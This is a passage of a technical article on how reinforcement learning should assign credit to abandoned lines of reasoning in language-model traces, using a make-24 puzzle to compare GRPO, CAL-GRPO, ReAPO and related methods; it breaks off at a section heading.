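# How reinforcement learning should credit exploratory dead ends in reasoning

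## Reasoning traces, rewards and three kinds of dead end

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A trace runs to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for school-level problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models. Much of a long trace doesn't lead to the solution. The model tries an idea, finds that it fails, goes back to an earlier point and continues differently. The abandoned line of reasoning is a dead end, and the return from it is backtracking.

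Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes successful attempts more likely. Most traces mix useful steps with abandoned ones. The update could encourage the abandoned steps as part of finding solutions, leave them alone, or discourage them as mistakes and wasted text. This choice affects accuracy, trace length, how widely the model searches, and whether its trace still shows the model's uncertainty.

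### Three ways to miss 24

A small puzzle shows the problem. The task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each of the four numbers once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. The solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), because 8 ÷ 3 is 2⅔, 3 − 2⅔ is ⅓, and 8 ÷ ⅓ is 24. People find it hard because the intermediate results are fractions. On NRICH's *3388*, a puzzle page for schools, the pupil who solved it used a spreadsheet to go through the combinations, while others reached 24 only by using square roots, factorials or base nine.

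Suppose a model is trying to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3. It might write 8 × 3 = 25, see no way to remove the extra 1 with the remaining 8 and 3, and move on. That dead end contains a false statement. Or it might write 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22 and move on. The arithmetic is correct, but the attempt fails. Or it might compute 8 ÷ 3, note that the result is not a whole number, and give up on division. Its mistake was giving up, since everything it wrote about the numbers is true and it was two operations away from the answer.

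Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether the line containing it can succeed. If the model had multiplied correctly and got 24, the line would still have failed, because no combination of 24 with the remaining 3 and 8 makes 24. A single rule for dead ends may therefore fit badly. A wrong product is an error on any line, while adding up the four numbers is an ordinary thing to check. The abandoned division contains both a very good step and a bad decision, so a rule that treats the whole passage alike gets one of them wrong.

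Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, measured the effects of such failures. They collected traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on the same number game, logic-grid puzzles and planning problems. A second model labelled what each step did. A program then replayed the steps as a tree and calculated whether a correct solution was still reachable at each branch. Traces containing a derivation that their earlier results did not permit had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with other traces of the same length on the same task. Rejecting a workable branch for a false reason, as happened to 8 ÷ 3 above, showed no such increase (an odds ratio of 0.87). Instead, it wasted text. In the median case the model spent 37.5% of the trace away from the branch, and it went back in only 5% of cases. They do not count leaving a branch that really was dead as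 a failure.

The figure of 2.9 pools errors that the model dropped with errors that it kept. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the unsupported derivations, so much of the harm probably comes from false statements that went straight into the answer and never became dead ends.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already named the habit of dropping good lines of reasoning too soon, calling it underthinking. In one of its examples, the model QwQ-32B-Preview found a workable approach within 411 tokens, left it, wrote about 7,270 more and finished with a guess. The paper reports that over 70% of wrong responses contain at least one line that could have led to the right answer. That figure seems unreliable. Two other models judged each line after being given the correct answer, and in a validation test they approved about 18% of lines that had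 ended in a wrong answer. If such misjudgements were independent, a response consisting of five hopeless lines would have a 63% chance of containing at least one that the judges approved. Li and colleagues also had trouble identifying premature abandonment, as their human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that the program had flagged. The behaviour does occur, but nobody has a firm estimate of how common it is.

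Wang and colleagues proposed to discourage hasty switching while the model writes, by lowering the probability of words that announce a change of approach, such as "alternatively". But those words also announce sensible switches. Across the three tasks in *ARBOR*, half of the switches with such a word left a branch that was already dead. On the number game, where the model changes line about every seven steps, 71% of all the switches that the program detected left a dead branch. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise treats changing course as a core part of reasoning, and attributes the damage to doing it hastily and often.

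### From a reward to an update

The simplest training signal is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. It is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the puzzle, a few lines of code can check whether an expression uses each number once and comes to 24. A rollout is one complete response the model produces in training, including both the trace and the answer.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. In reinforcement learning this rule for choosing is the policy, and each token is an action. Policy-gradient training works out, for each token in a rollout, which change to the model's parameters would make that token more probable. It then moves the parameters in that direction or in the opposite one, depending on how the rollout turned out. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, which Bista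 (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, applies to reasoning traces, the update is proportional to

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here R is the reward, x the prompt, yₜ the token at position t and π the policy. ∇ is the direction of steepest increase, and b is a baseline, the number R is compared with. The update makes every token in the rollout more likely if R exceeds b and less likely if R is below b. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one and so cannot all rise together. A good baseline makes the update much less noisy.

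The natural choice is the value, which is the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from a given point in the trace. The advantage of an action is the change in value it produces: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value at point s and Q(s, a) is the value once the model has taken action a there. If the model solves the puzzle 25% of the time from the prompt and 90% of the time once it has written 3 − 8 ÷ 3 = ⅓, then writing that line first has an advantage of +0.65. A failed attempt also has an exact advantage, which depends on what the model would otherwise have done.

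Nobody can read these values off the model, so training has to estimate them. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the value at each token, which gives each token its own advantage but roughly doubles the memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the others:

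advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token in the rollout then receives that one number. Imagine four rollouts on the puzzle, one of them correct.

| Rollout | Steps in the trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 3 = 25, dropped; 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22, dropped; then 8 ÷ 3, 3 − 8 ÷ 3 = ⅓, 8 ÷ ⅓ = 24 | 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) | 1 | +1.73 |
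| B | 8 ÷ 3, dropped because it is not a whole number | "no solution" | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22, dropped; then 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 × 3, with two numbers unused | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 8 ÷ 3, 3 − 8 ÷ 3 = ⅓, then 8 × ⅓ | "no solution" | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct rollout therefore scores 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and the others score −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. This follows the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of rollouts to compute the variance. Dividing by one fewer gives +1.5 and −0.5, and leaving out the standard deviation, as some accounts of GRPO do, gives +0.75 and −0.25, but the signs stay the same.

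In rollout A, the false product and the fruitless sum get the same +1.73 as the solution. In rollout D, the model finds the hard part, ⅓, but then multiplies where it should divide, and both steps get −0.58. The sum that comes to 22 appears word for word in A and C, but gets positive credit in A and negative credit in C. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states as a theorem that with a reward only at the end and one baseline for the whole group, the advantage cannot depend on the token's position. GRPO therefore distinguishes between rollouts but not between the steps within one. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that call software tools. A call gets positive credit whenever the rollout ends well, even if it didn't help, and a correct early step gets negative credit whenever a later call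 spoils the answer.

The size of the push also depends on the other rollouts in the group. If three of the four had been correct, each correct rollout would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the one failure −1.73, even with the same text. If all four fail, which is quite possible on a puzzle this hard, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from any of its dead ends. The usual GRPO objective also averages over the tokens in each rollout, so each token gets a smaller push in a long trace than in a short one.

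GRPO still works despite this. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works reasonably well on a single reasoning trace, but finds it much weaker for agents that act over many turns. Over enough rollouts, the upward and downward updates to a step that appears equally often in successes and failures should roughly cancel.

Developers can assign credit more finely by training a process reward model to score the individual steps of a trace. *DeepSeekMath* tried this in 2024. It normalised the step scores across the group and gave each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards, which worked better than outcome rewards alone. But with this method, the false product in rollout A would still receive credit from the good steps after it. The scores also depend on how people or programs label steps that come after an error.

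The credit a step gets changes how the model searches next time, and researchers track that change with entropy and pass@k. Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over the possible tokens, measures how spread out the model's choice of next token is. If four ways of opening the puzzle are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits; if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. A model that solves each of two puzzles half the time and a model that always solves one and never the other both have 50% accuracy on a single try, but the first has a pass@4 of 94% and the second is still at 50%. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early example of this kind of difference, in which its reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority voting among samples but not pass@k.

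### Reward, tolerate or penalise

Plain GRPO rewards or penalises a dead end according to whether the rollout containing it succeeds or fails. A method designed to handle dead ends would assign them credit separately.

Rewarding dead ends means giving abandoned attempts positive credit, on the assumption that a model that tries more will find more. In the puzzle, this would lead the model to produce more sums like the one that comes to 22, but also more errors like 8 × 3 = 25 and more remarks that 8 ÷ 3 is not a whole number. A narrower version would reward only backtracking. The model would then get the same reward for abandoning the false product as for abandoning the division that leads to 24.

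Tolerating dead ends means setting their credit to zero and training on the rest of the trace. In rollout A, the update would act only on the steps from 8 ÷ 3 to 24. In rollout B, the dead end is the entire trace, so only the answer "no solution" would receive the −0.58. The wrong product and the habit of quitting at a fraction would persist, except to the extent that the solution becomes more likely and replaces them. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) starts from a related principle, that a step deserves more credit when later reasoning uses what it established. The sum of 22 would earn little credit under that principle because no later step builds on it.

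Penalising dead ends means giving them negative credit even when the rollout succeeds. This corrects the arithmetic error in 8 × 3 = 25. It also makes the model less likely to try 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22, a attempt that took little effort and whose result was reported correctly. The model can adapt by choosing better approaches or by trying fewer of them. For the abandoned division, the effect depends on which words are penalised. Penalising only the words that reject the fraction encourages the model to continue with the division, while penalising the whole passage makes 8 ÷ 3 itself less likely, even though the solution needs it.

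## Calculating the credit a failed attempt deserves

Rewarding, tolerating and penalising dead ends are fixed rules, and each works badly for some dead ends in the 24 puzzle. The alternative is to calculate how much credit each failed attempt deserves. This is easiest when the model makes separate attempts and a program checks each answer, because it's then clear where an attempt ends and whether it failed. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics for this case.

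The model gets a problem and up to K attempts. After a wrong answer, it receives a short message saying so and tries again with its earlier attempts still in its context. The process stops at the first correct answer or after attempt K. Training aims to raise the probability that one of the attempts succeeds, which Ildiz and colleagues call Verification@K, or Ver@K. Later attempts can build on earlier ones, unlike the samples in pass@k.

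### What a failure leaves behind

Call the whole sequence of attempts and messages a trajectory, and let R be 1 if it ends in a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Since the log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its attempts, the policy gradient splits into one term per attempt:

∇ρ = Σᵢ E[ R × ∇ log π(yᵢ | sᵢ₋₁) ]

Here ρ is the probability of success within K attempts, yᵢ is attempt i, and sᵢ₋₁ is everything in the model's context before that attempt. The sum covers only the attempts the model actually makes.

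In the term for attempt i, R still depends on how the later attempts turn out. Replacing R with its average over those later attempts leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If attempt i succeeded, R is certain to be 1. If it failed, the average of R is V(sᵢ), the probability that a later attempt succeeds given everything written so far. So the credit for attempt i, before subtracting a baseline, is

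rᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) V(sᵢ)

where rᵢ is 1 if attempt i itself is correct and 0 otherwise. A success is worth 1. A failure is worth the chance of success that it leaves behind, and a failure on the last attempt is worth nothing.

Suppose the model has two attempts. The first succeeds with probability 0.4. With probability 0.3 it fails informatively, which helps the second attempt succeed with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3 it fails uninformatively, and the second attempt succeeds with probability only 0.1. In the 24 puzzle, an informative failure might be the rollout that found 3 − 8 ÷ 3 = ⅓ and then multiplied by it. Once the model knows the answer is wrong, it only has to divide instead. An uninformative failure might be answering 8 × 3 with two numbers unused, which gives the model little help on its second attempt.

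The baseline is the average credit, 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.64, which is also the overall probability of success. Subtracting it gives an advantage of +0.36 for the success, +0.06 for the informative failure and −0.54 for the uninformative one. A failed attempt can therefore have a positive advantage, and training should make this one slightly more likely. Training should still favor succeeding straight away, which has six times the advantage.

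A failure gets positive credit when the model is more likely to succeed after it than before it, despite having one fewer attempt left. This can happen only if failures differ in what they reveal. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p, and the chance of later success is V after any first failure, then the baseline chance of success before the first attempt is p + (1 − p)V. This is never less than V, so no first failure could get positive credit.

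V also depends on the model as much as on the text. The same failed attempt may have a V of 0.7 for a model that can find the mistake in it and 0.1 for a model that can't, so the correct credit changes as training proceeds.

### One reward for the whole trajectory

The simplest training scheme gives every attempt in a trajectory the same reward R, much as GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. On average, this scheme gives exactly the credit derived above, even though a hopeless first attempt gets full credit whenever the second succeeds.

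In the example, every attempt in a successful trajectory scores 1 − 0.64 = +0.36 and every attempt in a failed one scores −0.64. An informative first failure leads to success 70% of the time, so its average score is 0.7 × 0.36 − 0.3 × 0.64 = +0.06. An uninformative first failure leads to success 10% of the time, so its average score is 0.1 × 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.64 = −0.54.

Using one reward for the whole trajectory makes the first attempt's credit noisier. Its variance is 0.23, compared with 0.14 for the exact credit, and the difference of 0.09 comes from luck in the second attempt. Ildiz and colleagues prove more generally that, for each attempt, the gradient estimate from a single trajectory reward has at least as much variance as the estimate from exact credit. The variances are equal only if there is a single attempt or V is always 0 or 1.

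That guarantee covers the plain policy gradient, but practical training adds normalisation and averaging. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined models that run code during their reasoning and are trained on a single final reward. After a call failed, the models tended to call the tool again, and they retried more often in trajectories that ended in a wrong answer. Every retry in those trajectories received negative credit, even if it ran correctly. The training objective averaged over tokens, which gave long trajectories more weight, and in 73.6% of batches this weighting turned the total credit on tool calls from positive to negative. In the run studied, the share of calls that executed successfully fell, and accuracy dropped below that of a model trained without tools. A scheme that assigns the right credit on average can therefore still discourage recovery when long failed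 trajectories contain most of the recovery attempts.

### Scoring each attempt by its own result

Exact credit requires V, which nobody can observe directly. One shortcut, which Ildiz and colleagues call the naive attempt-level scheme, scores each attempt only by whether it was correct, compared with other rollouts at the same attempt number. This reduces noise, because luck on the second attempt no longer affects the first attempt's score, but it optimises the wrong objective because it ignores whether a failed attempt helped later ones.

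Let p be the first attempt's chance of success and q the second attempt's chance after a failure. The probability of success within two attempts is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Increasing p raises this probability by (1 − q) times the increase, since a first-attempt success only matters when the second attempt would have failed. The naive scheme leaves out that factor, so it devotes too much of the update to the first attempt. If the model already corrects 90% of its failures, an increase in p raises the probability of success within two attempts by only a tenth as much, yet the naive scheme gives it full weight.

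Their remedy, Calibrated Attempt-Level GRPO (CAL-GRPO), puts the factor back. It multiplies the naive advantage at attempt i by

wᵢ = (1 − p̂ᵢ₊₁) × (1 − p̂ᵢ₊₂) × … × (1 − p̂_K)

where p̂ⱼ is the share of rollouts reaching attempt j that succeed there. The product estimates the probability that all later attempts fail. For the last attempt, the weight is 1. In the experiments they also rescale the weights to average one and divide the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

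In the example, 40% of second attempts succeed, so the first attempt's weight is 0.6. The table leaves out the rescaling and the division by the standard deviation.

| First attempt | Exact credit | One reward for the trajectory | Naive | CAL-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | +0.36 | +0.36 | +0.60 | +0.36 |
| Fails informatively | +0.06 | +0.36 or −0.64, averaging +0.06 | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| Fails uninformatively | −0.54 | +0.36 or −0.64, averaging −0.54 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

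CAL-GRPO gives the success the correct credit but gives both failures −0.24, the average of their correct values, +0.06 and −0.54. It treats them the same because it uses only whether an attempt failed. The proof that its gradient is unbiased assumes that each attempt depends on the problem and the number of earlier attempts, but not on their content. Under that assumption, nothing in a failed attempt can help a later one. The formula r + (1 − r)V can reward a useful failure, but CAL-GRPO, the practical method derived from it, never does.

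Ildiz and colleagues compared the three practical schemes on competition problems from the MATH dataset and on text mazes, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. With two attempts allowed on MATH, CAL-GRPO had the highest Ver@2, followed by the naive scheme and then the single trajectory reward. CAL-GRPO gained mostly by succeeding more often on the second attempt after the first had failed. The naive scheme improved the first attempt and used the fewest attempts overall. The pattern was much the same on the mazes, except that on the smallest ones all three methods ended close to perfect and CAL-GRPO only got there sooner.

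This agrees with the algebra, but the evidence is limited. The MATH curves come from a single training run with attempts of at most 512 tokens, a small fraction of a long reasoning trace. Only the two-attempt results for the smallest and largest mazes are averaged over several runs.

A third task was closer to an informative failure. The model had to write the shortest valid path through a chain of numbered states, and in one version either of the last two states before the goal could be a trap. The trap stayed in place for both attempts, and the model couldn't know beforehand which state it was. Guessing afresh each time succeeds at least once in two attempts with probability 1 − (½)² = 0.75. A model that reaches the end of the chain and takes the other route on its second attempt if it hits the trap could succeed every time.

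Accuracy did level off near 0.75 for all three methods, and CAL-GRPO was the first to rise above that level. The exact formula would give hitting the trap nearly full credit if the model has learned to switch. CAL-GRPO gave it negative credit and still did best, presumably because it put more of the update on the second attempt, where the switching happens. The naive scheme did worst, below even the single trajectory reward. Ildiz and colleagues attribute this to the scheme penalising first attempts that were useful for the retry. A trajectory reward gives those attempts some credit for the later success.

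### Minimising the number of failures

Ver@K does not distinguish between a success on the first attempt and one on the last. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the expected number of failed attempts before the first success as its objective. Its method, Retry-Aware Policy Optimization, gives a failed attempt no credit for a later success.

Let αₘ be the probability that the model needs attempt m at all, and qₘ the probability that this attempt succeeds. The expected number of failures is the sum, over every k, of the probability that the first k attempts all fail:

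E[failures] = Σₖ (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₖ)

Differentiating and collecting the terms for each attempt gives

−∇E[failures] = Σₘ αₘ cₘ ∇qₘ

where cₘ is the expected number of further attempts if attempt m fails. Each factor has a plain meaning. Raising the success rate of attempt m helps only when the model reaches it, and then it saves the cₘ attempts that a failure would have required.

Two assumptions turn this into a training rule. The first is that a failed attempt affects the chances that later attempts succeed only by having failed, not through its content. The second is that cₘ is the same for every m. This holds, for example, if every attempt after the first succeeds with the same probability q, in which case c is 1/q. Because c is constant, it only scales the update, and the rule is to reward each attempt by its own result.

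The method pools the rewards from all attempts at a problem, including retries. It normalises them as GRPO does and applies each attempt's advantage only to that attempt's tokens. A failed attempt gets a reward of 0, which can't exceed the mean, so its advantage is never positive.

Before normalisation, this is the same expected update as the naive scheme's. The naive scheme's gradient is therefore biased for Ver@K but correct for a different goal, at least under these assumptions. This agrees with the experiments of Ildiz and colleagues, in which the naive scheme produced better first attempts and fewer attempts overall.

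Failures go unrewarded because of the assumptions, not the objective. Suppose the model in the earlier example can retry without limit at the same odds. After an informative failure, it would fail 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43 more times on average, for a total of 1.43 failures. After an uninformative one, it would fail 9 more times on average, for a total of 10. The average total over all first attempts is 3.43, so the total after an informative failure is two below average. Training the model to minimise failures exactly would therefore encourage informative failures.

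Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too conservative, and their data support this. As they trained the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of retries that repeated the failed answer fell almost to zero, so the retries were using information from the failed attempts. Ruling out a common wrong answer should help more than ruling out a rare one, so failures probably differ in value.

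The method still worked well. The table shows average first-attempt accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, with no feedback at test time. Training allowed two attempts per rollout.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.1% | 21.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.0% | 28.8% | 31.0% |

Some of this gain comes from generating more text, because ReAPO produces up to twice as many responses per problem as the GRPO runs it is compared with. On the 1.7B model, in a single run, GRPO with a doubled group size had the same average as ReAPO, 22.1%, though ReAPO generated about 20% to 30% fewer tokens. With a longer response limit, ReAPO led 23.4% to 22.8%. The clearest result is on a 0.6B model solving school-level problems, where ReAPO needed 39% fewer tokens to reach the best accuracy of GRPO with a doubled group size, and 31% fewer to match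 GRPO trained for twice as many steps.

A more direct test of the credit rule compares ReAPO with the approach in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also retries after failures but gives the whole trajectory one reward. ReAPO did better on the 0.6B model throughout training. However, the trajectory reward is noisier, and it trains for success within two attempts, while the test scored only the first. The trajectory reward is also correct on average for Ver@K, so the result doesn't show that it misjudges failures.

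ReAPO also has practical limits. On multiple-choice questions, a retry may earn credit just because the first attempt ruled out an option, even if the reasoning is no better. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, ReAPO penalises a valid solution. And because the attempts share one token limit, a long first failure can leave too little room for the retry. Near the end of training the 4B model, over half of ReAPO's trajectories hit the limit, compared with under 10% for GRPO. Accuracy fell for both methods late in training, and Dao and colleagues report results from step 500, before most of the decline.

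### Penalising the answer and keeping the search

All the schemes so far give one score to a whole attempt. But a failed attempt may contain a good search followed by a bad decision to stop, as when the model computed 8 ÷ 3 and then gave up on it. Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, separate the search from the decision to stop. Their models answer questions about small details in large images, such as the text on a distant sign, by zooming in on one region after another.

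When the model gives a wrong answer in training, the method removes the answer and the final piece of reasoning but keeps the earlier zooms. It then inserts a sentence about inspecting a different region and forces another zoom. This repeats until the model answers correctly or runs out of budget. The update treats the resulting continuous search as one trajectory, so early zooms receive credit for an eventual success. Each wrong answer becomes a separate training example whose loss includes only the removed reasoning and answer, so the method penalizes answering too early and not the zooms that came before.

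The same 8-billion-parameter model reached 66.0% on the VisualProbe benchmark's hard questions, compared with 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It reached 59.4% when unsolved problems were given extra attempts from scratch, which suggests that the earlier search was worth keeping. In training, 18% to 29% of failed first answers led to a correct one after the forced continuation.

The penalty accounts for a small part of the improvement. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 70.3% to 67.8%, and accuracy on the hard questions only from 66.0% to 65.1%. Most of the benefit on hard questions must come from continuing the search and the rest of the training.

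The credit for the shared search is also still crude, because every zoom in a successful trajectory gets the same score, including the useless ones. Even though the reward penalized overlapping zooms, the trained model revisited regions without gaining new information in 63.2% of trajectories, compared with 1.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Persistence and repetition increased together, and a score based on the final result can't be used to distinguish them.

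### How the goal changes the credit

The informative failure in the example receives a credit of +0.06 when the goal is success within two attempts. If only the first attempt counts, it receives −0.40, the same as any other failure. Neither credit is more correct in general, because they serve different goals. When a program can run tests and try again, training should give credit to a failure that helps the next attempt. A system that has to answer once, with nobody checking, gains nothing from a retry, though training on retries may still improve its first answer.

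A discount factor can balance these goals by setting how much credit an attempt gets for later success. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model to play games and complete shopping tasks in up to three rounds, each starting from the same position. A round's credit is its own reward plus the rewards of later rounds, multiplied by a factor γ for each round of delay, so later rewards count for nothing at γ = 0 and in full at γ = 1.

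The same discount applied to the two-attempt example gives these advantages:

| Goal | Succeeds | Fails informatively | Fails uninformatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only (γ = 0) | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Later success worth 60% (γ = 0.6) | +0.46 | −0.12 | −0.48 |
| Later success worth 90% (γ = 0.9) | +0.38 | +0.01 | −0.53 |
| Success within two attempts (γ = 1) | +0.36 | +0.06 | −0.54 |

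The same informative failure earns negative credit when γ is below about 0.87 and positive credit when it is above, because a higher γ discounts delayed rewards less.

The trade-off appears in their results. On the game Minesweeper, the model succeeded in the first round 44.1% of the time, below the 52.0% of the best model trained on single rounds. By the third round it had reached 74.4%, compared with 55.1% for the other model. On the shopping task, it was also behind in the first round, at 67.8% against 73.4%, but ahead by the third, at 89.1% against 75.2%. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, however, the model was slightly ahead from the start, so learning to explore doesn't always reduce first-round success. The best discount was about 0.6 for Sokoban and shopping, and 0.9 for Minesweeper, where a lost game can reveal the position of a mine.

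Another goal is efficiency, which can be measured in failed attempts or in tokens. Minimising failed attempts can favour an informative failure, as the example with unlimited retries showed, but minimising tokens may not if that failure is long. Dao and colleagues count attempts in their objective, so a failure of 3,000 tokens counts the same as one of 30, unless the trajectory reaches its length limit.

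### From separate attempts to a single trace

In most reasoning traces, only the final answer is checked. The model tries 8 + 8 + 3 + 3, gets 22 and moves on. The derivation still applies because it doesn't require each attempt to end in a checked answer. Every step before the final answer has r = 0, so its advantage is the change in value. A dead end deserves positive credit if the model is more likely to solve the problem after abandoning it than it was before trying it.

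*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of success at each token of a reasoning trace. In one example, the model answers a geometry problem with 1, then corrects this to ½, and the estimate rises after the correction. In another, it rises when the model changes strategy. In two failed traces, the estimate drops at the wrong formula or arithmetic slip, well before the final answer. Credit based on these estimates would penalise a mistake and reward the recovery from it within the same dead end. These are four selected examples with estimated values, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often it works.

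The practical methods carry over to a single trace less well than the formula does. The naive scheme, CAL-GRPO and ReAPO all need a separate result for each attempt, but within a trace every abandoned line would count as a failure and get negative credit. That amounts to a flat penalty on dead ends, with the drawbacks already seen in the 24 puzzle.

The checker's message also gives the model information that an uninterrupted trace lacks. Some of the 0.7 in the example comes from knowing for certain that the first answer was wrong. Li and colleagues found that models miss many of their own errors, so a similar failure inside a trace would often go unnoticed and be worth less. Sarch and colleagues had no reference answer at test time, so they trained the model to judge whether to accept each answer or keep searching. Without that training, overall accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.6%.

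Some of the benefit remains even when the model gets no feedback. ReAPO's gains are on first attempts, and *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports slightly better results than single-attempt training when the model has only one try. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a better first answer came from more backtracking within the attempt or from less.

Estimating V within a trace is possible but takes a lot of compute. The direct method cuts the trace, samples many continuations and counts how many succeed. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses this method to compare continuing from the cut with starting afresh, with the same total number of tokens. This is a fairer test of a dead end than checking whether the model eventually succeeds, because the tokens used on the dead end could have gone toward another start. About a third of the ambiguous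 points it examined still had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight continuations, so labeling them "good" or "bad" would be inaccurate.

Estimating a small advantage takes far more samples than that. If the true value after a failure is 0.7 and the baseline is known to be 0.64, about 230 continuations are needed to make the 0.06 gap twice the standard error. With eight continuations, the standard error is about 0.16, and the estimated value of the informative failure in the example would often fall below the baseline.

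## Whether abandoned attempts help the answer that follows

Measuring the value of one dead end takes hundreds of continuations, but researchers can average over many dead ends to estimate whether they help or harm the rest of the trace. Much of the evidence is correlational, showing that traces with more dead ends more often end in a wrong answer. In a few experiments, researchers delete or insert a dead end and measure what changes. The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict, and only the experiments provide direct evidence of how much credit a dead end deserves.

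### Counting failed steps

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 hard science questions, with 16 traces per question. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, converted each trace into a graph of reasoning steps and marked the steps in abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the marked steps as a share of all steps. In the 24 puzzle, rollout A dropped two attempts before the three steps of its solution, so it would score 2/5. "Failed" here means abandoned, so a trace that went straight to 8 × 3 = 24 and submitted it would score 0 even though its answer is wrong.

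Hard questions produce both more dead ends and more wrong answers, so a plain correlation between the two would mean little. Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's average, which leaves only the differences between attempts at the same question. A lower failed-step fraction still went with higher accuracy for all ten models and both sets of questions. Shorter traces and traces with less review of earlier steps also tended to be more accurate, but less consistently. On mathematics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead did better when it reviewed more.

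Feng and colleagues then sampled 64 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random choice, and it beat choosing by length or by amount of review. Choosing among finished traces doesn't change how the model wrote them, so this result isn't causal evidence, although Feng and colleagues call it that.

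A model whose dead ends did no harm could produce the same result. Suppose it tries up to three approaches, each of which works with probability ⅓, and stops as soon as one does. It solves the problem 70% of the time. Its successful traces contain 0.74 dead ends on average and its failed traces always contain three, only because the model stops once it succeeds. Picking the trace with the fewest dead ends would therefore find a correct trace whenever the sample contained one.

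### Deleting a failed branch

Feng and colleagues also intervened directly by editing traces. They took 80 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT oss 120B, all with wrong final answers, and cut each one at the end of a failed branch. The model continued from that point eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the average accuracy of the continuations.

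| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed attempts raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. Value was therefore lower after these attempts than before them, which would give them a negative advantage on average.

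Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases what the model explores next, even after it backtracks. That would explain why summarizing the branch helps less than deleting it. The summary removes the long working but still mentions the approach, so some of its influence probably remains. But the difference is clear in only one of the four rows. For DeepSeek-R1, it is just over one point, which is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure.

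The summary results are also evidence about whether it helps the model to know that an approach failed. If it does, a summary should beat deletion, because a model with no record of the failure may repeat it. Summaries did not beat deletion in any of the four rows. Either these failures held little useful information or the summaries lost it.

The edited traces had all ended in a wrong answer, and this selection alone can produce an apparent gain. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of success before a branch that raises it to 70% or lowers it to 30% with equal probability, so the branch has no effect on average. But in 70% of the traces that fail, the branch lowered the chance, so the average chance of success after the branch among failed traces is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%. Deleting the branch restores it to 50%, an apparent gain of 8 points. Selection probably explains part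 of the measured gain, and making the same edits in traces that ended correctly would show how much.

### Inserting a failure

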